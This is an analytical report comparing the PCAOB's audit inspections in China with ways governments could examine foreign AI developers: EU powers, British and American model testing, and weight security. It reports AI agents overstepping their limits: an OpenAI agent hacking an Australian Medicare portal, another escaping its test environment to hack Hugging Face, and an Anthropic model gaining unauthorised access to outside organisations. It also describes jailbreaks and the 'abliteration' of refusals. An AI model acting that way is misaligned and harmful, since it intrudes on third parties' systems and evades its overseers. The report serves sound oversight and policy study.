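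Williams said the number and type of deficiencies matched what the board had found at first inspections in other countries, though she gave no figures. Her explanation is plausible, because a firm that has never been inspected has had less reason to document its work to an inspector's standard. But these two firms have less excuse than a small local firm would, because both belong to global networks whose American members had been inspected for nearly 20 years.

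There were other signs of weak auditing in China. In September 2022 the SEC charged Deloitte's Chinese affiliate with failing to perform even basic audit tasks (Ho 2022, *SEC Fines Deloitte China for Audit Failures*). The firm had asked some clients to choose their own samples for testing and prepare their own audit papers, and it paid a $20 million penalty, according to GRIP's *Deloitte-China to pay $20m penalty*. A client that picks its own samples can leave out false invoices. The new inspections almost certainly did not lead to this case, because the fieldwork in Hong Kong had just begun.

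Poor inspection results did not put any company's listing at risk. The HFCAA punishes a foreign government for blocking inspectors but has no penalty for what they find.

### The first penalties

In November 2023 the PCAOB announced its first penalties under the agreement. PwC's affiliates in mainland China and Hong Kong paid a combined $7 million because their staff had cheated widely on internal training tests. The board also fined Shandong Haoxin, a smaller Chinese firm, over what it called a "false audit report" on Gridsum, a data analysis company. Haoxin had audited three years of Gridsum's accounts in one day, according to Bloomberg Tax.

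The PwC case illustrates the value of routine inspection. The PCAOB discovered the cheating on training tests while inspecting the Hong Kong firm. The SEC's earlier requests for papers had started from a suspicion about a particular company, and nobody pursuing such a suspicion would have asked for a file on training tests.

Haoxin said it had cooperated with the investigation "to the full extent we were allowed under Chinese regulation", even though China had promised complete access a year earlier. This suggests that the firm, at least, thought Chinese law still limited its cooperation. The wording may also have been a lawyer's caution, since Chinese auditors still need official consent before they hand anything over.

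The board has continued to penalise individuals and firms. In March 2024 it sanctioned three partners at KPMG's Chinese affiliate, according to a headline listed in Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026).

### How much of the market inspectors have covered

The two firms in the 2022 test audited 40 percent, by market value, of the US-listed companies with auditors in mainland China or Hong Kong. The PCAOB expected its inspections to cover firms auditing 99 percent by the end of 2023. It could do this quickly because a few large firms audit most of the valuable companies. Its next reports also described deficiencies at the Deloitte and Ernst & Young affiliates in mainland China and Hong Kong, which together led the audits of 60 companies, according to Thomson Reuters.

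Covering the remaining 1 percent meant visiting many small firms. In December 2025 a PCAOB board member said in a statement on the budget that inspectors had visited "dozens" of firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, and had covered every one that audited US-listed companies at the time. Haoxin's one-day audit suggests that the small firms deserved attention, even though their clients make up little of the market.

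Such coverage means that inspectors have visited each firm at least once and read parts of some files, not that they have checked 99 percent of the audits.

### Does inspection improve audits?

George Botic, then the PCAOB's acting chair, cited two academic studies in a September 2025 speech, *Financial Statement Auditors*. One of them, Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016), made use of the fact that some countries admitted American inspectors and others refused. It compared foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those whose auditors it could not. The auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its controls, and their clients' accounts showed fewer signs of managed earnings.

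Countries that admit inspectors may also have better courts, stricter local regulators or more honest companies, and any of these could improve audits without the PCAOB's help. Lamoreaux found that access was associated with better audits even in countries with a good regulator of their own. This makes it less likely that the inspectors were only making up for weak local supervision, but better courts or more honest companies could still explain the result.

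Nemit Shroff's *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* (2020) found that inspections made it easier for the inspected audit firms' non-US clients to raise outside money, presumably because lenders and investors trusted their accounts more. If so, the host country's companies gain from letting the inspectors in, a point an American negotiator could reasonably have made in Beijing.

Neither study covers mainland China after 2022, and the evidence since then is thin. Botic said in his speech that inspectors had reported critical findings at every firm they inspected in China and Hong Kong. After three years of access, he was still only "hopeful" that inspections would improve the firms' work, and he would probably have mentioned good evidence of improvement if he had it.

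The inspection reports cannot settle the matter either, because the PCAOB looks at different audits each year and warns readers against comparing the results over time. Its main tool for improving a firm is also partly hidden from the public. When inspectors criticise a firm's quality control system, the firm has 12 months to fix the problem. The board publishes the criticism only if the firm fails to satisfy it, so outsiders never see what successful firms fixed.

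For now, the studies of other countries are the best reason to expect better audits in China. Inspections exposed bad work in China, which has some value even if the firms improve slowly, because investors can avoid an auditor like Haoxin.

### What inspectors still could not reach

A Chinese company can list in New York with an auditor outside China. About 70 companies based in mainland China went public in the United States in roughly the first nine months of 2025, and Botic said most of them used auditors outside China. He promised to examine these audits closely.

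The PCAOB can inspect an American auditor much more easily. But the client's records and staff are still in China, so the auditor may hire a local firm to do some of the work. If that firm's part in the audit is small enough, it does not have to register with the PCAOB, and the board does not inspect unregistered firms. The American auditor must supervise the local firm and be able to produce the audit papers. If it supervises badly, investors are relying on an unknown Chinese firm's work under an American firm's name.

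On 4 December 2025 the PCAOB sanctioned TPS Thayer, a firm in Sugar Land, Texas, for violations that included failing to reasonably supervise an unregistered firm in China (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026). One case does not show how common it is for an American auditor to use such a firm. But the HFCAA gives Chinese companies a reason to choose this arrangement, because its trading ban depends on where the auditor is based. A company with an auditor in Texas would keep its listing even if China shut inspectors out again.

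If an inspection law covered only the company that releases a model, an AI developer could use the same gap by leaving part of the training or safety testing to a contractor in another country. Auditors at least have to record who did which part of the work.

The PCAOB also has no power over the people who run the companies. It can fine an auditor for missing a fraud and send what it finds to the SEC, but managers in China are about as hard to reach as they were in 2011. Access has made it easier to discover a fraud, but investors who lose money to one are hardly more likely to get it back.

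### Pressure from Washington

In 2025 the strongest pressure on the arrangement came from the United States. In May, Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee advanced a measure to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC. The Senate parliamentarian, who rules on what a budget bill may contain, removed it, according to CFO Brew's *Acting PCAOB chair defends embattled PCAOB* (2025). In July, Williams resigned at the request of Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair.

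Abolishing the PCAOB could have endangered access to China even if the SEC had kept every inspector, because the PCAOB, a nonprofit corporation, had signed the 2022 agreement and the SEC was not a party to it. China might have accepted the SEC as a successor or used the change to reopen the terms.

Other politicians wanted Chinese companies off American exchanges whether or not China admitted inspectors. In May 2025 Representative John Moolenaar and Senator Rick Scott asked the SEC to delist 25 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Baidu, over alleged ties to China's military. China opened the audit files to keep its companies listed, and it has less reason to keep them open if the companies may be delisted anyway.

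In February 2026, just after three new leaders joined the PCAOB's board, Atkins told the Senate Banking Committee that oversight of Chinese auditors would be "one of the main issues" for the new board, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins* (2026). MLex quotes him as saying that board members would look at whether there was "robust access by competent auditors operating by our rules".

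Taken literally, Atkins's sentence is about auditors' access to Chinese companies' records, while the 2022 agreement is about inspectors' access to auditors. He was speaking off the cuff and may have meant both. But the literal reading fits the concern about American firms that audit Chinese companies from a distance. An inspector can read such an auditor's entire file and still learn little if the auditor saw only what the client chose to show.

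### Inspectors in Shanghai

In October 2026 Demetrios Logothetis, the PCAOB's new chair, spent four days in China. He watched an inspection in Shanghai, and on 14 October he met the head of the CSRC and a vice minister of finance in Beijing, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). Caixin reports that he was the first PCAOB head to visit the mainland since the agreement took effect, and that the American side repeated that it would not lower its inspection standards there.

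The location of the inspections matters more than the chair's meetings. In 2022 the inspectors worked in Hong Kong, and critics asked how the PCAOB could vouch for access to the mainland when its inspectors had not gone there. By 2026 it was inspecting on the mainland. The chair's visit was a staged event that both governments wanted to go well, but it would have been awkward to arrange if Chinese officials had been withholding files.

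The formal record also points to continued access. The PCAOB must consider at least once a year whether to make a new determination, and in December 2025 its *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* listed none in effect. When the first penalties came out in 2023, the accounting analyst Ron Kiima asked Bloomberg Tax how long China would put up with the embarrassment. He and other sceptics expected that China might shut the inspectors out, but it has not done so in the four years since the signing.

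Most of this evidence comes from the PCAOB, which would look bad if access failed. But a refusal to admit inspectors would be hard for China to hide, and the board's critics in Congress would have publicised one. Quieter obstruction, such as a company keeping sensitive papers from its auditor, is harder to rule out.

Access may have lasted partly because it has done China little harm. The inspection reports do not name the companies, the fines fall on accounting firms, and the most sensitive state-owned companies have delisted from New York. If the inspectors had exposed corruption by a senior official, China would have had more reason to end access.

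### A weaker inspector

The PCAOB has kept its access to China but lost staff and funding. The SEC cut the board's 2026 budget by nearly 10 percent, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB seeks input on its strategic priorities*, and the new budget set the board's staff at 817. Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the board was about to close the office that represents investors' interests.

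Enforcement has also slowed. Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* counts 37 completed actions in 2025, 27 percent fewer than the year before. Of the 33 that concerned the performance of an audit, nearly three-quarters came in the first half of the year, before Williams left. The board may be trying to reverse this. In November 2026 it set up five specialist enforcement units (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*). It is too early to know whether they will bring more cases.

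The inspections are harder to judge. The rate of serious deficiencies at the biggest American firms recently fell to 8 percent. The CLS Blue Sky Blog calculates that the earlier trend would have given a rate between 14 and 17 percent, and it puts the odds that chance explains the drop at 1 in 14,000. It also quotes a law firm's advice in July 2026 that "there has never been a better time" to challenge the board's findings.

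Some of the improvement is probably real. Bloomberg Law's *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator* (2025) reports that Botic described a decline in major flaws in September 2025, months before the new members arrived. But his figures were preliminary, and firms can contest findings before the board approves the final report. The firms may have improved while the regulator also became more lenient.

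These figures cover American firms, so they do not show that the PCAOB has been lenient with Chinese ones. But the same board approves the reports on both, and Logothetis wants to change how it chooses audits everywhere. In April 2026 he said that inspectors should use each firm's internal assessments to identify risky clients and areas of the accounts, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). He argued that this could let the board inspect more audits.

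Giving audit firms some influence over which audits are inspected could work well at a firm that is honest about its weaknesses, but at a dishonest firm it would help managers steer inspectors away from their worst files. PwC's Chinese and Hong Kong staff cheated on the firm's internal tests, which is a reason to be careful about trusting what a firm reports about itself. In 2022 the Americans insisted that Chinese officials have no say in which audits the PCAOB chose, but the agreement would not stop the PCAOB from giving the audit firms some say.

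The HFCAA does not protect against weak inspections either. The board must make a determination if a foreign government prevents it from carrying out complete inspections, but not if it has too few inspectors or stops asking difficult questions. China might even prefer a weak inspector to none, because its companies would keep their listings and face less scrutiny than under a strong one.

The law that created the PCAOB requires it to pay salaries comparable to those in the private sector. The board member who spoke on the 2026 budget called this "essential" to the PCAOB's effectiveness and named keeping talented staff as one of the risks it faces. A government that won access to a foreign AI lab would have the same problem, probably in a worse form, because it would have to compete for experts with the labs it inspects.

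## Who can examine a foreign AI developer today?

As of December 2026, no government is publicly known to have the kind of access to a foreign AI developer that the PCAOB has to Chinese auditors. The European Union can demand documents and test models. Britain tests American models with the companies' permission, and the United States tests Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. Australia had no AI law like the EU's in June 2026, when an American company's AI agent broke into an Australian government website.

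### The Medicare portal

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. In June OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, early on 19 June Australian time, and took public and non-public data.

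OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the email until the following afternoon. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

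The email arrived 83 days after the breach. OpenAI itself may not have known about the breach for up to 54 of those days, so an inspector reading its incident files in July would probably have found nothing. A right to see the files, or a duty on OpenAI to report, could have eliminated most of the remaining 29 days of delay.

OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records, personal information or passwords, and offered to provide supporting evidence. Services Australia could look for traces of the agent on its own server, but only OpenAI had the records showing what the agent had been told to do and whether it had tried the same thing elsewhere.

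Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects of the breach minor. The Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologised for the breach and its slow response, and that it is unclear whether the breach violated any Australian law.

### Degrees of access

An outsider can examine an AI developer in several ways, and each answers different questions.

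| Access | What an examiner can establish | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Querying a model | What it does and refuses in the tests tried | What it could do with better prompts or without safeguards |
| Running the weights and studying the internals | How it behaves after outsiders modify it, and how easily its refusals come off | How the developer trained it, and what other models the developer has |
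| Reading training records | The computing and data used, the results of safety tests, known incidents | Anything that staff did not write down or the company left out |
| Questioning staff | The reasons for decisions, and where records are missing | Whatever staff forget or are afraid to say |
| Visiting data centres | The number and type of chips, and the physical security | What the chips are calculating |

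Having more of one kind of access does not make up for lacking another. Someone with a full copy of a model's weights can test it for months without learning that the company has a stronger model, something an engineer there could tell them in a minute.

Querying is the cheapest method, but a failed test is hard to interpret. If a model does not write a working cyberattack, it may lack the skill, the examiner may have asked badly, or a safeguard may have stopped it. Some safeguards are part of the model, which was trained to refuse certain requests. Others are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs, and only the company running the model can switch those off. An examiner therefore needs the developer's help to find out the most a closed model can do, even when only asking it questions.

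An examiner with the weights can run the model without the screening programs and weaken its learned refusals, for example by "abliteration", which edits out the internal pattern behind them. The examiner can also study the model's internal activity, but there is no reliable way to prove that a large model has no hidden behaviour.

### What the European Union can demand

The EU has the strongest legal powers over foreign developers. Its AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* points out. Article 54 requires a developer from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it before putting a model on the market. The representative keeps the technical documentation and deals with the regulator. Developers of open-source models are exempt from Article 54 unless the model is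 powerful enough to count as a "systemic risk". American law has a rule similar to Article 54 for foreign auditors.

Developers have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025. The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, lists the main powers:

- Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information.
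- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model and obtain access for that purpose.
- Article 93 lets it order corrective measures.
- Article 101 lets it impose fines.

When the Commission makes a request under Article 91, it must state the purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers. If the documents are not enough to show whether a developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. It may appoint independent experts to do this. It can request access through the model's API, the connection that customers' software uses, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording seems broad enough to cover a model's internals, though a developer would probably dispute the details.

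Under Article 93 the Commission can take a model off the European market. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said in September that "in extreme cases" it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The fixed sum is the higher figure for companies with turnover below €500 million. The Chinese developer Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, so a €15 million fine would take about a sixth of it. A developer can be fined for refusing to answer a request for information, even if it has broken no other rule.

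These articles don't let Commission officials enter a developer's offices or data centres, or summon a foreign engineer as a witness. Even if they allowed entry, the Commission would need the host country's consent to do it abroad. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which may partly make up for this. But the channel depends on people choosing to come forward, and a Chinese engineer who used it might risk prosecution under the secrecy laws that frightened the auditors.

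### The first European requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were not as simple as their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. The Office also asked developers of systemic-risk models about their extra duties. The technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission was asking leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

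In October she disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the requests concerned two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient.

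The clearest practical advantage of a legal power is being able to demand more than a developer offers. Australia had to take what OpenAI offered, while the Commission could say that what it received wasn't enough and set a deadline for the rest.

Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. One likely difficulty is that its duties apply to models that a company puts on the EU market, and OpenAI's agent was still in testing. If the experts who doubt that the Act applies are right, the EU lacks some powers over models in testing, which include the most capable and least restricted ones.

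The Commission also has to hear about an incident before it can look into it. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from "a company blog post". Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act, so the complaint may be partly about timing.

All publicly known uses of the new powers so far have been requests for documents, but the AI Office is also preparing for model testing. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support that work, Professor Abate, whose field includes the verification and control of AI systems, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

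The Commission can send a request from Brussels without anyone's permission, but the developer's government can obstruct the reply. For example, the export ban in China's Data Security Law could put a Chinese developer in the same position as the auditors.

The United States has no equally broad ban, but its government is not neutral. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, houses the American centre for testing AI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". American labs that find EU regulators too intrusive can therefore complain to the centre.

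### Britain's voluntary arrangements

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests advanced models but has no legal power to demand access to them. American developers give it access by agreement, in some cases before they release a model. The British government's memorandum with OpenAI, signed in July 2025, is not legally binding.

The institute can still examine a model more closely than a paying customer can. In July 2026, it and its American counterpart compared a Chinese model with leading American ones. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the testers ran the closed American models with their system-level safeguards disabled, which the public cannot do.

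On this evidence, examiners have so far gained deeper access to American models through voluntary cooperation than through European law. A developer benefits from cooperating because UK AISI may find dangerous abilities that its own staff missed, and a government's interest in the results can be good publicity. The developer also has less reason to fear UK AISI, which cannot fine it.

The weakness of voluntary testing is that the company can refuse. In Hong Kong in 2022, the PCAOB chose which audits to inspect and added more after it arrived. A voluntary tester can ask for a particular model, but the developer decides whether to provide it, how early and for how long. The developer could leave out an internal agent like the one that broke into the Medicare portal. A tester that depends on the company's goodwill for the next model may also hesitate to publish harsh findings about this one,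 although there is no public evidence that UK AISI has done so.

### How the United States tests Chinese models

In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department has since renamed the centre CAISSI, but the centre published most of its tests of Chinese models as CAISI. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluates what its mandate calls adversary systems.

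CAISI has no power to make a foreign developer cooperate. Members of Congress have proposed bills to regulate frontier developers, but none had become law by early December 2026. Even if a law covered foreign companies, American officials would still need China's consent to visit a lab in Beijing.

However, many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so CAISI can examine the models without asking the developers. In 2025, it ran three DeepSeek models from their weights and compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

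The biggest differences were in security. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports that one DeepSeek model was 12 times more likely than the American models to be taken over by malicious instructions. CAISI also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. With these prompts, BABL AI says, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. TechRepublic gives ranges of 95 to 100 percent and 5 to 12 percent. The two outlets may be describing different models or types of request, but both report a very large gap.

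CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the method in more detail. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own cloud servers, using the settings Z.ai recommends. It did not use an API from Z.ai or any other company. It chose a compressed version of the model because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its own users.

The testers then had to make sure that a low score would reflect the model and not a mistake in their set-up. They reran two benchmarks for which Z.ai had published scores and reproduced the results. For mathematics, they used a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, because scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. A developer that refused all contact could make these checks harder, but Z.ai had published enough for CAISI to do them without its help.

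CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable model with published weights when it was released in June 2026, and roughly equal to an OpenAI model from December 2025. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused in ten tests that asked it to develop working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

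### Checking a developer's own claims

Independent tests are most useful when they contradict the developer's claims. DeepSeek's published results put its V4 Pro model about level with American models that were two months old, but CAISI (2026) found it closer to one that was eight months old.

CAISI puts all the models on one scale, using a method first developed for human exams. The method estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, from the pattern of successes and failures. On this scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which DeepSeek's figures suggested it matched, scored 999. The difference in the odds is:

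10^((999 − 800) / 400) ≈ 3.1

Opus 4.6 would therefore solve about 75 percent of tasks that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving. The best American model in the comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 1260 and would solve about 93 percent of them.

Some of the gap comes from tests that DeepSeek could not have prepared for. On a public set of programming problems, V4 Pro scored 74 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 79. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, they scored 44 and 60. The gap may be wider on PortBench because V4 Pro's training had fitted it to the public problems, though the two tests also measure somewhat different skills.

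CAISI has a stake in the results, since its mandate includes ensuring American "dominance" of international AI standards. It says that it committed to its benchmarks beforehand and so did not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. Anyone who doubts the results can download the same weights and repeat the public tests, but outsiders cannot repeat the private ones, on which V4 Pro looked weakest. The PCAOB's inspections don't allow even this partial check, because outsiders never see the audit files.

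Running a developer's model can also reveal things the developer is unlikely to volunteer. CAISI (2025) asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, politically sensitive questions in four languages. Its answers in Chinese matched about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7 percent for its answers in English. A foreign inspector who tested the model only in English would have missed most of its agreement with the party.

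### What published weights leave hidden

The weights contain the result of training but no usable record of it. An examiner cannot tell from them how much computing power the developer used, where its data came from or whether it copied another company's model. They also contain no information about the developer's own safety tests or how well it guards its computers.

CAISI tested the downloadable model, not the product that Z.ai's customers use. Z.ai may add screening programs to its own service, and CAISI warns that tests through an API could give different results, especially on security and safeguards. The downloadable model is the right one to test for judging the danger from criminals, since they could download it.

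The developer also decides when the examination can start. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on 23 July, but could run only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. Their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability is based on one benchmark of 41 tasks, so it is less certain than their estimates for other models.

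They still learned that Kimi K3 never reached the most serious level of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the best American models did so on about 20 of the 41 tasks. In a separate simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 finished all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, so this result is weaker evidence about attacks on a well-run company.

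Z.ai went further with its next model, GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks while security partners it had vetted tested the model. This was a sensible precaution, because nobody can recall weights after thousands of people have copied them, but it let Z.ai choose who examined the model during those two weeks.

Most importantly, a company can keep its best model private. CAISI was comparing publicly available models when it said that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek may have had a better model in April 2026, and American labs almost certainly did. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was internal, so the Australians could not have learned about it by testing OpenAI's published weights.

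American access to Chinese models therefore depends on a business decision that Chinese companies can reverse at any time. The Chinese government could also forbid the companies to publish their models. When China refused to release the audit papers, they at least remained in the files, and the PCAOB could read some of them later. If Chinese labs stopped publishing, CAISI could keep testing the models it had already downloaded, but these would soon be out of date.

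### How China treats foreign models

China regulates AI services offered to the public on the mainland, including those from foreign companies. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Officials can also inspect a provider, which must then explain the source, scale and labelling of its training data and how its algorithm works.

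On paper, Chinese officials can ask a foreign provider about its training, whereas neither UK AISI nor CAISI can require a provider to share that information. Under technical guidance issued in 2024, the provider tests its model by preparing at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including political ones, and must get acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of a sample. A company that builds its service on someone else's model is supposed to use one that the authorities have on file.

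These rules matter little to the leading American labs as long as they stay out of the Chinese market. OpenAI, for example, cut off API access from mainland China in 2024. The Chinese authorities can have a foreign service blocked for breaking the rules, but the rules don't let them examine a developer that does not want Chinese customers. But they can copy CAISI's method. OpenAI has published the weights of its gpt-oss model, so a laboratory in Beijing can test it as easily as one in Maryland.

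### Australia's planned regulator

On 10 November 2026, after the Medicare breach, the Australian government announced an AI safety regulator and accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. Australia's AI Safety Institute would do the checks. The government plans to introduce legislation for these powers in 2027.

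The reporting duty fits the Medicare case best. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes a recommendation to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour (conduct that goes against the developer's intentions). If OpenAI had been required to report the breach within a few days of its staff documenting it, the Australian government would have learned of it in August.

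It would not have helped before then, because OpenAI apparently found the breach only by searching its old records. The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm, which could give them a reason to watch their agents more closely. The planned standards would require security controls at every stage of a model's development, so they might cover internal agents, which European law may not cover.

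Checking models will be harder than receiving reports. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to check them. The standards would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia, but the penalties for refusing a check are not yet known. OpenAI's staff, records and most capable models would still be abroad, and an Australian examiner would see only what the company and the American government allowed.

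## Could the audit terms work for AI labs and model weights?

In 2022 China agreed that American inspectors could choose which audits to examine, read complete files, question the auditors and pass what they learned to the SEC. Negotiators could copy these terms into an agreement on AI, with models and training runs in place of audits. But inspectors who could read a model's weights would have access to the developer's main asset, while an audit file only describes a company's assets.

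### Choosing models and training runs

The PCAOB could freely choose which audits to inspect partly because it knew which ones existed. Every company listed in the United States publishes accounts with a named auditor's opinion. An AI developer advertises the models it sells, but it also has internal models, unfinished training runs and failed experiments that outsiders don't know about. A right to inspect any model would be of little use to inspectors who didn't know which models existed.

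The developer would therefore have to declare them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies confidentially report their large groups of AI chips and what they do with them. The proposal covers work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months, including training frontier models. The inspecting state would have to check that the declarations are accurate, that the declared work follows the rules, and that nobody has left out anything large.

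Audit practice suggests a way to check developers' declarations. In Hong Kong, the PCAOB added audits to its list late, which left the firms little time to tidy up the files. An AI inspector could likewise pick training runs at random after the developer submits its list. But the inspector would still depend on the developer's own list, whereas the PCAOB never had to rely on a list from the firms it inspected.

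Even a declared model can be hard to identify. A developer may change the weights several times between the main training and the release, and may run different versions for different customers. *Summary* (2026), a condensed version of a longer report by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, considers the risk that a developer might submit a weaker model for testing than the one it uses.

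### Records without redactions

An AI inspector would want to see the training code and data, logs of computing use, safety test results, and the weights. Baker and colleagues point out that a list of a company's chips and data centres is much less useful to a competitor than its weights and algorithms. A host state might therefore be fairly willing to release the list but still refuse everything else.

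Weights can leave a building very quickly. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and stores each one in a single byte. A byte is eight bits, so the model takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A network link of 10 gigabits per second carries 10 billion bits every second:

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds

Copying the weights would take about 13 minutes, and a drive that holds a terabyte fits in a pocket. Storing each parameter in two bytes would double the copying time, but that would probably still be short enough to worry the developer.

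The same calculation suggests a defence, which is to give the inspector a very slow link.

| Speed of the link | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |
| 1 kilobit per second | about 250 years |

A link of one kilobit per second carries about 125 characters of plain text each second, several times faster than people read. An inspector could question a model over it all day and read every answer without taking away a useful part of the weights. The developer would still have to be sure that data could not leave the room any other way.

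The 2022 agreement had its own procedure for viewing restricted data without copying them, but the PCAOB could keep the data if it needed them to support a finding. Hardly any state would accept that exception for the weights of its best model. But without the exception, an inspector who found a dangerous capability would have no evidence to present if the developer disputed the finding.

Developers that publish their weights have no such secret to protect, though an inspector would still want their training records. Harack and colleagues also observe that an inspection adds no risk if the other state's spies already have the information. They wrote in 2025 that no civilian AI data centre was believed to be secure against a serious attack by a capable state. Some of the information a host government wants to protect may therefore no longer be secret, though the government could hardly use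 this as an argument for letting inspectors in.

Visits to buildings may be easier to arrange than access to records. Harack and colleagues think someone walking through a data centre would see the layout, machines and cabling, which are roughly what an inspector goes there to check, but would be very unlikely to notice anything highly sensitive. They advise states to keep AI computers away from military equipment so that this remains true.

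Arms control offers ways to limit what a visit reveals. Nuclear inspectors, for example, have weighed and measured covered objects instead of looking at them directly. This is a form of managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets. But there are millions of AI chips in the world, so inspectors could examine a data centre thoroughly once and then check only samples.

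### Interviews with researchers

Interviews need no new technology, and a large violation would involve many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people credited in the technical paper on OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 in the one on Meta's Llama 3, and 1,254 in the one on Google DeepMind's Gemini. These counts probably leave out many of the people who built and maintained the data centres.

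The audit agreement is a poor model for questioning a developer's employees, because Chinese officials took part in the interviews. Baker and colleagues suggest that the developer regularly send its relevant employees to a building that the inspecting side has secured. All visits would last the same time, so nobody who talked to the inspectors would stand out by staying longer. This would give the inspectors much more than China conceded in 2022.

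Harack and colleagues doubt that interviews would be reliable when the stakes are high. The host could keep anyone who had seen a violation away from the interviewers, or give the secret work only to people it trusted. Their objection is stronger for a small state-run project than for a commercial lab whose staff often change jobs.

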